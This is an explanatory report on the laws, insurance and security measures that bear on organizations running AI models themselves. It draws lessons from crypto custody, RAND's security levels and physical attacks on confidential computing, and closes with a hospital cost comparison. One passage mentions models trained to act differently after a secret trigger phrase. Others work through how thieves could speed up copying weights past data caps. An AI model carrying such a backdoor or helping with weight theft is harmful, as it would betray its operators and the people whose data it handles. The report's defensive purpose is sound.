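The EU's AI Act covers more organizations because some of its duties depend on what people use AI for. A company that uses Kimi to rank job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, will have to follow the system's instructions for use, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company built the ranking tool itself, it will also have a developer's duties, such as testing and documentation. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses like hiring. They will apply in the same way whether the company runs the model in-house or uses one hosted by another company.

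| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Duties from running a model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | None |
| EU AI Act | Model developers, and organizations that build or use high-risk systems | Depends on the use |

This system has a gap when a company installs a provider's licensed weights. Theft of those weights from the company could harm strangers, but the two American laws put their duties on the developer. The provider can pass some of those duties on to the company by contract.

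California's reporting rules also have a gap. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft that causes neither. The EU's code of practice, which developers of the most powerful models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to report such a theft within five days. The EU's approach is more useful for learning how often weights are stolen, because most thefts would probably cause no visible injury at first.

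Older laws may matter more for an ordinary organization that runs a model. The EU's data protection law usually requires it to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a leak of personal data. A customer of a hosted model often has the same duty, but can try to recover some of the cost from the provider. An organization that runs public weights on its own machines usually has no provider to claim against.

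None of the three AI laws has an equivalent of Japan's reserve rule. They don't require anyone to set money aside for the people a model might harm, so victims would have to sue and hope that whoever was responsible could pay.

### Insurance

An organization could buy insurance instead of setting money aside, but coverage for crypto has been small compared with the largest thefts. In 2019, the American exchange Coinbase announced a policy covering up to $255 million in its hot wallets, about 4% of Binance's loss. Few public figures show what insurers have paid after crypto thefts, so it's unclear how much of the damage they absorb.

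Coverage for AI is newer, and some insurers are trying to avoid it. Since January 2026, the standard liability forms used by many American insurers have included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. But some insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed policies for losses caused by faulty AI tools. An organization that runs its own model can't assume its existing policy covers the loss if an agent deletes a customer's files.

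Correlated failure makes this risk hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 organizations, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, a $200 million fund will cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

If the whole 1% risk comes from one flaw in software that all the customers use, the expected payout is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in one year out of 100. It would need a fund 50 times as large, or a limit on what it pays after a shared failure. With such a limit, the policies would not fully cover customers' losses in the year when they all had claims.

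## What should an organization running its own model copy from crypto custody?

Nobody can recall stolen weights, and insurance may not cover the damage, so an organization running its own model depends heavily on prevention. Crypto custodians have had more than fifteen years to learn which precautions help, and six of those precautions have a counterpart for models. The ones that protect staff and their computers carry over better than the ones that lock the asset away, because a model is useful only while it is running.

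| Precaution in custody | Public weights | Licensed weights | Private weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little value online | Protects records and logs | Also protects spare copies | Also protects spare copies |
| Independent approvers | Protect permissions and software | Also protect the weights | Also protect the weights |
| Withdrawal limits | Do nothing for the weights | Work if the customer can't bypass them | Work for large files |
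| Separate staff devices | Work well | Work well | Work well |
| Verified software | Works well | Works well | Works well |
| Rehearsed revocation | Cuts off the model's access | Can sometimes stop the model too | Cuts off the model's access |

### Little value kept online

A thief who empties a hot wallet gets only what is in it, which is why Japan makes exchanges keep at least 95% of customers' coins in cold storage. An exchange can serve its customers from the rest, but a model can run only when all of its weights are in the memory of connected machines, so an organization can't keep a working model in cold storage.

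The rule also applies to copies that aren't in use, such as backups, old versions and models awaiting release. *Security*, a talk on protecting closed models, says that some laboratories' weights were still on researchers' laptops. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, advises laboratories to store weights only on servers and monitor every copy. For the strictest protection, it recommends keeping all weights that aren't in production on a completely isolated network.

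If the model's weights are public, the organization should apply the rule to its data. Suppose a hospital group has records on 2 million patients, of whom 20,000 are in its care this week. If the model can look up only those 20,000, an intruder who takes it over can reach only 1% of the records. Deleting old conversations limits the damage in the same way. Restricting data is probably the best use of the rule, because it helps even when every other defense has failed. The restriction inconveniences doctors, who need a quick way to add a patient who has just arrived.

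### Several approvers who check independently

In the earlier example, requiring two of three keys made a wallet about five times less likely to fail. A model uses its weights for every token, so nobody could approve each use. Approval suits rarer events, such as copying the weights somewhere new, replacing the program that runs them or connecting the model to another system.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization among the company's defenses against weight theft. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface can help by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights.

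Some of the model's actions need approval, although copying public weights doesn't. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% are irreversible, such as deleting a record, somebody has to check 20 a day. Checking all 2,000 at a minute each would take 33 hours. The lesson from Bybit is that the approver has to see the real request, so the request should come from the system that will carry out the action instead of the agent's summary.

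### Withdrawal limits and a one-terabyte file

An exchange can limit how much can be withdrawn in a day, or delay large withdrawals. Such delays, set at 24 hours, gave two of the robbery victims described earlier time to cancel the transfers. An organization can similarly protect secret weights by capping outgoing data, which works because the weights file is so large.

One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, and dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to copy it.

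| Outgoing limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 gigabytes per day | 100 days |

The daily cap would barely affect most organizations' normal use. Ten gigabytes of plain text is around 2.5 billion tokens, or 5 million answers of 500 tokens each. A large provider would need to raise the cap or send out less data. *Prevent Exfiltration*, part of a draft security standard for AI laboratories, suggests removing the model's working notes from each answer before it crosses the boundary.

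A slow theft gives the owner more chances to notice. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance each day of spotting the copying, a thief has about a 95% chance of finishing a 22-hour copy unnoticed, but only a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of finishing a 100-day copy. The thief's chance would be higher if the monitoring had a blind spot, because it would then miss the theft every day. Even an unnoticed thief would have to wait more than three months for the slow copy to finish, about as long as the best downloadable models have recently taken to catch up on public tests.

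Thieves can speed this up. A thief who would accept a worse model might compress the file to a quarter of its size, which would cut the time to 25 days and raise the chance of finishing unnoticed to 28%. If the building has ten connections and each has its own cap, the thief can use all ten. The Binance thieves bypassed the exchange's usual withdrawal process, and an intruder who controls a server could likewise switch off a cap in its software. *Prevent Exfiltration* therefore recommends enforcing the limit in hardware.

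Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on outbound data in place, and that doing so had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. RAND reports "heated debate" about such limits, which some experts thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group for a text model with a modest number of users, and the second for a service that sends out large amounts of video.

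A cap also doesn't protect small files. An organization that adapts a public model often stores the changes in an add-on file of perhaps one gigabyte. That file is the only secret part of its weights, and it could be sent out under the daily cap in less than two and a half hours. A million patient letters of 10 kilobytes each could be sent out in a day. With licensed weights, the customer runs the network, so the provider needs sealed equipment that the customer can't bypass.

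A cap doesn't protect public weights, because a thief can download them elsewhere. An organization running such a model should instead limit the model's actions, for instance to opening 50 patient records an hour. This limit is closer to an exchange's withdrawal limit, and it works in all three cases.

### Separate devices for privileged staff

Binance's attackers got in through engineers' work computers, which also ran code from strangers. The LastPass break-in, which exposed many crypto owners' stored keys, started similarly. According to RAND, the attackers used a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out.

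Anyone who can change the model's servers should therefore have a second laptop used only for that work, with no email, web browsing or downloaded tools. Laptops for six engineers would cost about $9,000 at $1,500 each. This precaution is probably the best value of the six. It works equally well for public, licensed and private weights, because an intruder wants the engineer's access in every case.

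For the separation to be real, the second laptops shouldn't accept commands from company-wide tools, because Binance's attackers moved between computers through an internal AI tool. Engineers will also be tempted to copy an access token to their ordinary laptop for emergencies. A small hardware key makes this harder because its secret can't be copied off. Greig reports that Binance has tightened device controls since the theft, but it isn't clear from the public account whether these include separate computers.

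### Verified software

Bybit's approvers trusted a website that attackers had altered. An organization can reduce this risk by letting its servers and laptops run only programs it has approved, which Anthropic does on its staff's devices. This restriction might not have stopped the fake coding test at Binance, because such tests usually run inside programming tools that developers' laptops have to allow.

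The organization can also check that the weights haven't been altered by computing a short fingerprint of the whole file and comparing it with the one the developer published, preferably on a different website from the download. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. This check matters most for public weights, which an intruder has more reason to alter than to copy.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one the developer released, but the developer's model may still be unsafe. Asking the model the same 200 test questions after every change should catch an accident, such as a badly compressed file, but it probably won't catch behavior that someone trained the model to show only after a secret phrase.

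Verifying where an ordinary program came from also doesn't show that it is safe. The flawed Coldcard software was genuine, and the malicious LiteLLM updates came through the project's real publishing account. Verification stops counterfeit programs, but the organization also has to block unnecessary outgoing connections in case a genuine program is harmful.

### Rehearsed revocation

Binance had to invent a way to cancel the thieves' permission while they were using it. An organization running a model can prepare by listing every system the model can reach, the access token it uses for each, and who can cancel that token. Unlike Bitcoin keys, these tokens can be cancelled.

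The list should include outsiders. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. This is less serious than copying the model's weights.

A useful drill starts at an inconvenient hour, with a night-shift employee who isn't an engineer disconnecting the model from the network. The engineer on call then cancels the model's tokens and issues new ones. Someone should time both steps, because the Binance thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Staff will hesitate to disconnect the model if doing so stops everyone's work, so the drill should include moving to a backup service.

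With licensed weights, the provider may also be able to stop the official installation by refusing to renew its approval.

### RAND's five levels

How much of this an organization needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
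|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor login, regular updates |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Multiparty approval, dedicated devices |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Complete isolation of weights outside production |

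The number of independent layers of defense also rises, from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Layers that share a flaw don't count as independent, and the same is true of multi-signature keys.

The levels are informed judgments, and nobody has tested them against actual break-ins. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

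The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including people from AI laboratories and chip suppliers, who are developing a standard for level 5. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, has called for a national effort (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). *Threat Model*, part of a draft of the standard, compares the attack that the standard addresses to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, a much larger effort than the five-month Binance campaign.

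RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the methods behind a model. A person can give away some of these methods in a short conversation, much as a thief can read out a seed phrase, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't protect them.

### Which level do the laboratories meet?

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level.

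Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the precise rating, but the company's own statements support a similar assessment. Its 2025 protections were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for governments. In an August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic said its security for its more capable models wasn't good enough. It also left sophisticated insiders, and states with new chains of unknown flaws, out of scope. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so by its own account Anthropic may not fully meet that level. The company added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard.

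OpenAI is harder to place because its 2025 safety framework defines a "High" security standard without saying which attackers it should stop. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, showed that they had broken into the company, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of copying its model weights, but the breach is worrying for a laboratory that needs to keep out government hackers.

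An organization running a public model can use RAND's levels 2 and 3 as a checklist for everything around the weights, because the criminal gangs that level 3 is meant to stop also want patients' records. The levels don't apply to the weights themselves, since RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of public weights.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is hardware that keeps weights encrypted or sealed off from the rest of the machine even while the model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer protects them. It works in four steps:

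1. The provider sends the weights in encrypted form.
2. The processor sets up a protected area and uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement of which software is running there.
3. The provider checks this statement, called an attestation, and sends the decryption key.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area and encrypts anything it writes to ordinary memory.

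Even an administrator with full control of the machine's software should then be unable to read the weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

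TEE.fail worked on recent Intel and AMD servers. Their processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so an eavesdropper can look for repeated patterns. The researchers used these patterns to recover a key that signs attestations. Someone with that key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the provider will send it the decryption key. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. *Security Architecture Overview*, another part of the draft standard, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for some of their protection.

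These attacks require opening the machine, and chip makers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore remains useful against remote hackers but is much weaker against a customer who has the machine on site.

A customer with licensed weights is in that position. A dishonest technician at any one of 100 sites might need only $1,000 of equipment, some skill and an undisturbed weekend to leak the model for everybody. The provider can send keys only to machines it recognizes, keep those machines in sealed cabinets with alarms, and inspect them. These steps help, but the provider then relies on locks and guards in somebody else's building, which the encryption was supposed to make unnecessary.

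A company that runs a public model on rented machines needs to keep its data secret, and the host holds the hardware. Confidential computing can stop the host's remote administrators from reading that data, but the company still has to trust anyone with physical access to the server.

### A hospital group chooses

Suppose an American group of five hospitals wants a model to summarize notes and draft discharge letters. Its 1,500 doctors and nurses each make 20 requests a day, averaging 3,000 tokens in and 500 tokens out. It can use a hosted model, run Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, or pay a specialist host, meaning a company that runs public weights for health-care customers.

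At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the hosted model costs 90 × $8 + 15 × $40 = $1,320 a day, or about $480,000 a year. For the in-house option, the machines cost roughly $560,000, based on the rent for Hyperstack's cluster. The table assumes that the specialist host charges 50% more than that and that each employee costs $200,000.

| | Hosted model | In-house | Specialist host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or machines | $480,000 | $560,000 | $840,000 |
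| Staff | 2 people, $400,000 | 6 people, $1.2 million | 2 people, $400,000 |
| Total per year | $880,000 | $1.76 million | $1.24 million |
| Likely failures | Outage, cut-off, changed model | Missed fix, absent engineer, ransomware | Bankruptcy, break-in at the host |
| Fallback | Specialist host | Specialist host | Another host with the same weights |

Every option needs the two people, because the hospitals have to manage logins, test the model and secure its connection to patients' records. A provider can't fix a connection that a hospital has left open. Running the model in-house requires four more engineers, so that each of the six is on call one week in six.

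The hosted model is the cheapest and most capable option, and its provider does most of the patching. But Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which the hospitals' lawyers may not accept for medical notes. A ten-hour outage would be a nuisance for discharge letters. The group could manage a longer cut-off if it had already tested its instructions on a specialist host's model.

Running the model in-house keeps the notes in the building if the group buys its machines instead of renting them. It also puts the model on the same network as everything else, so ransomware that locks the hospitals' records could disable the model at the same time. That threat may be growing. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) describes a letter with more than 100 signatories, which named hospitals among the likely targets of AI-assisted attacks. The fallback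 therefore has to be outside the hospitals' network, with its own logins.

In-house hosting costs $880,000 a year more than the hosted model. If a serious leak of records would cost $10 million, the extra spending pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of a leak by about nine percentage points. That seems unlikely, because the hospitals run the connection to the records in every case, and the SharePoint attacks suggest that in-house servers may be at greater risk. On running costs alone, in-house hosting would break even only if the group used the model nearly three times as heavily and the same cluster could handle the extra work.

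The specialist host costs $360,000 more than the hosted model, but the group may be able to negotiate stricter terms on its data, and it can move to another host without changing models. The main concern is the host's security. A small company may have fewer people watching its systems than Anthropic does, and one break-in could expose many hospitals. The group should ask for the results of outside security tests and for proof that its data is kept separate from other customers'.

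On these figures, the group should probably choose the hosted model and keep a specialist host ready as a fallback. If the lawyers reject the 30-day rule, the specialist host is the better first choice. A German group has another reason to prefer a specialist host, ideally a European one, because an American order could cut off foreign customers.

In-house hosting makes sense mainly for a group that already has the engineers, or that can't let records leave the building. Such a group should first test whether a smaller model writes good enough letters. Eight H100s would cost about $140,000 a year at Hyperstack's rate, a quarter of the full cluster's price, but the engineers would cost the same.

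Whichever option it picks, the group should switch to its fallback for an hour each month during a normal working day. It should also keep the old letter templates so doctors can write discharge letters themselves if both services fail.
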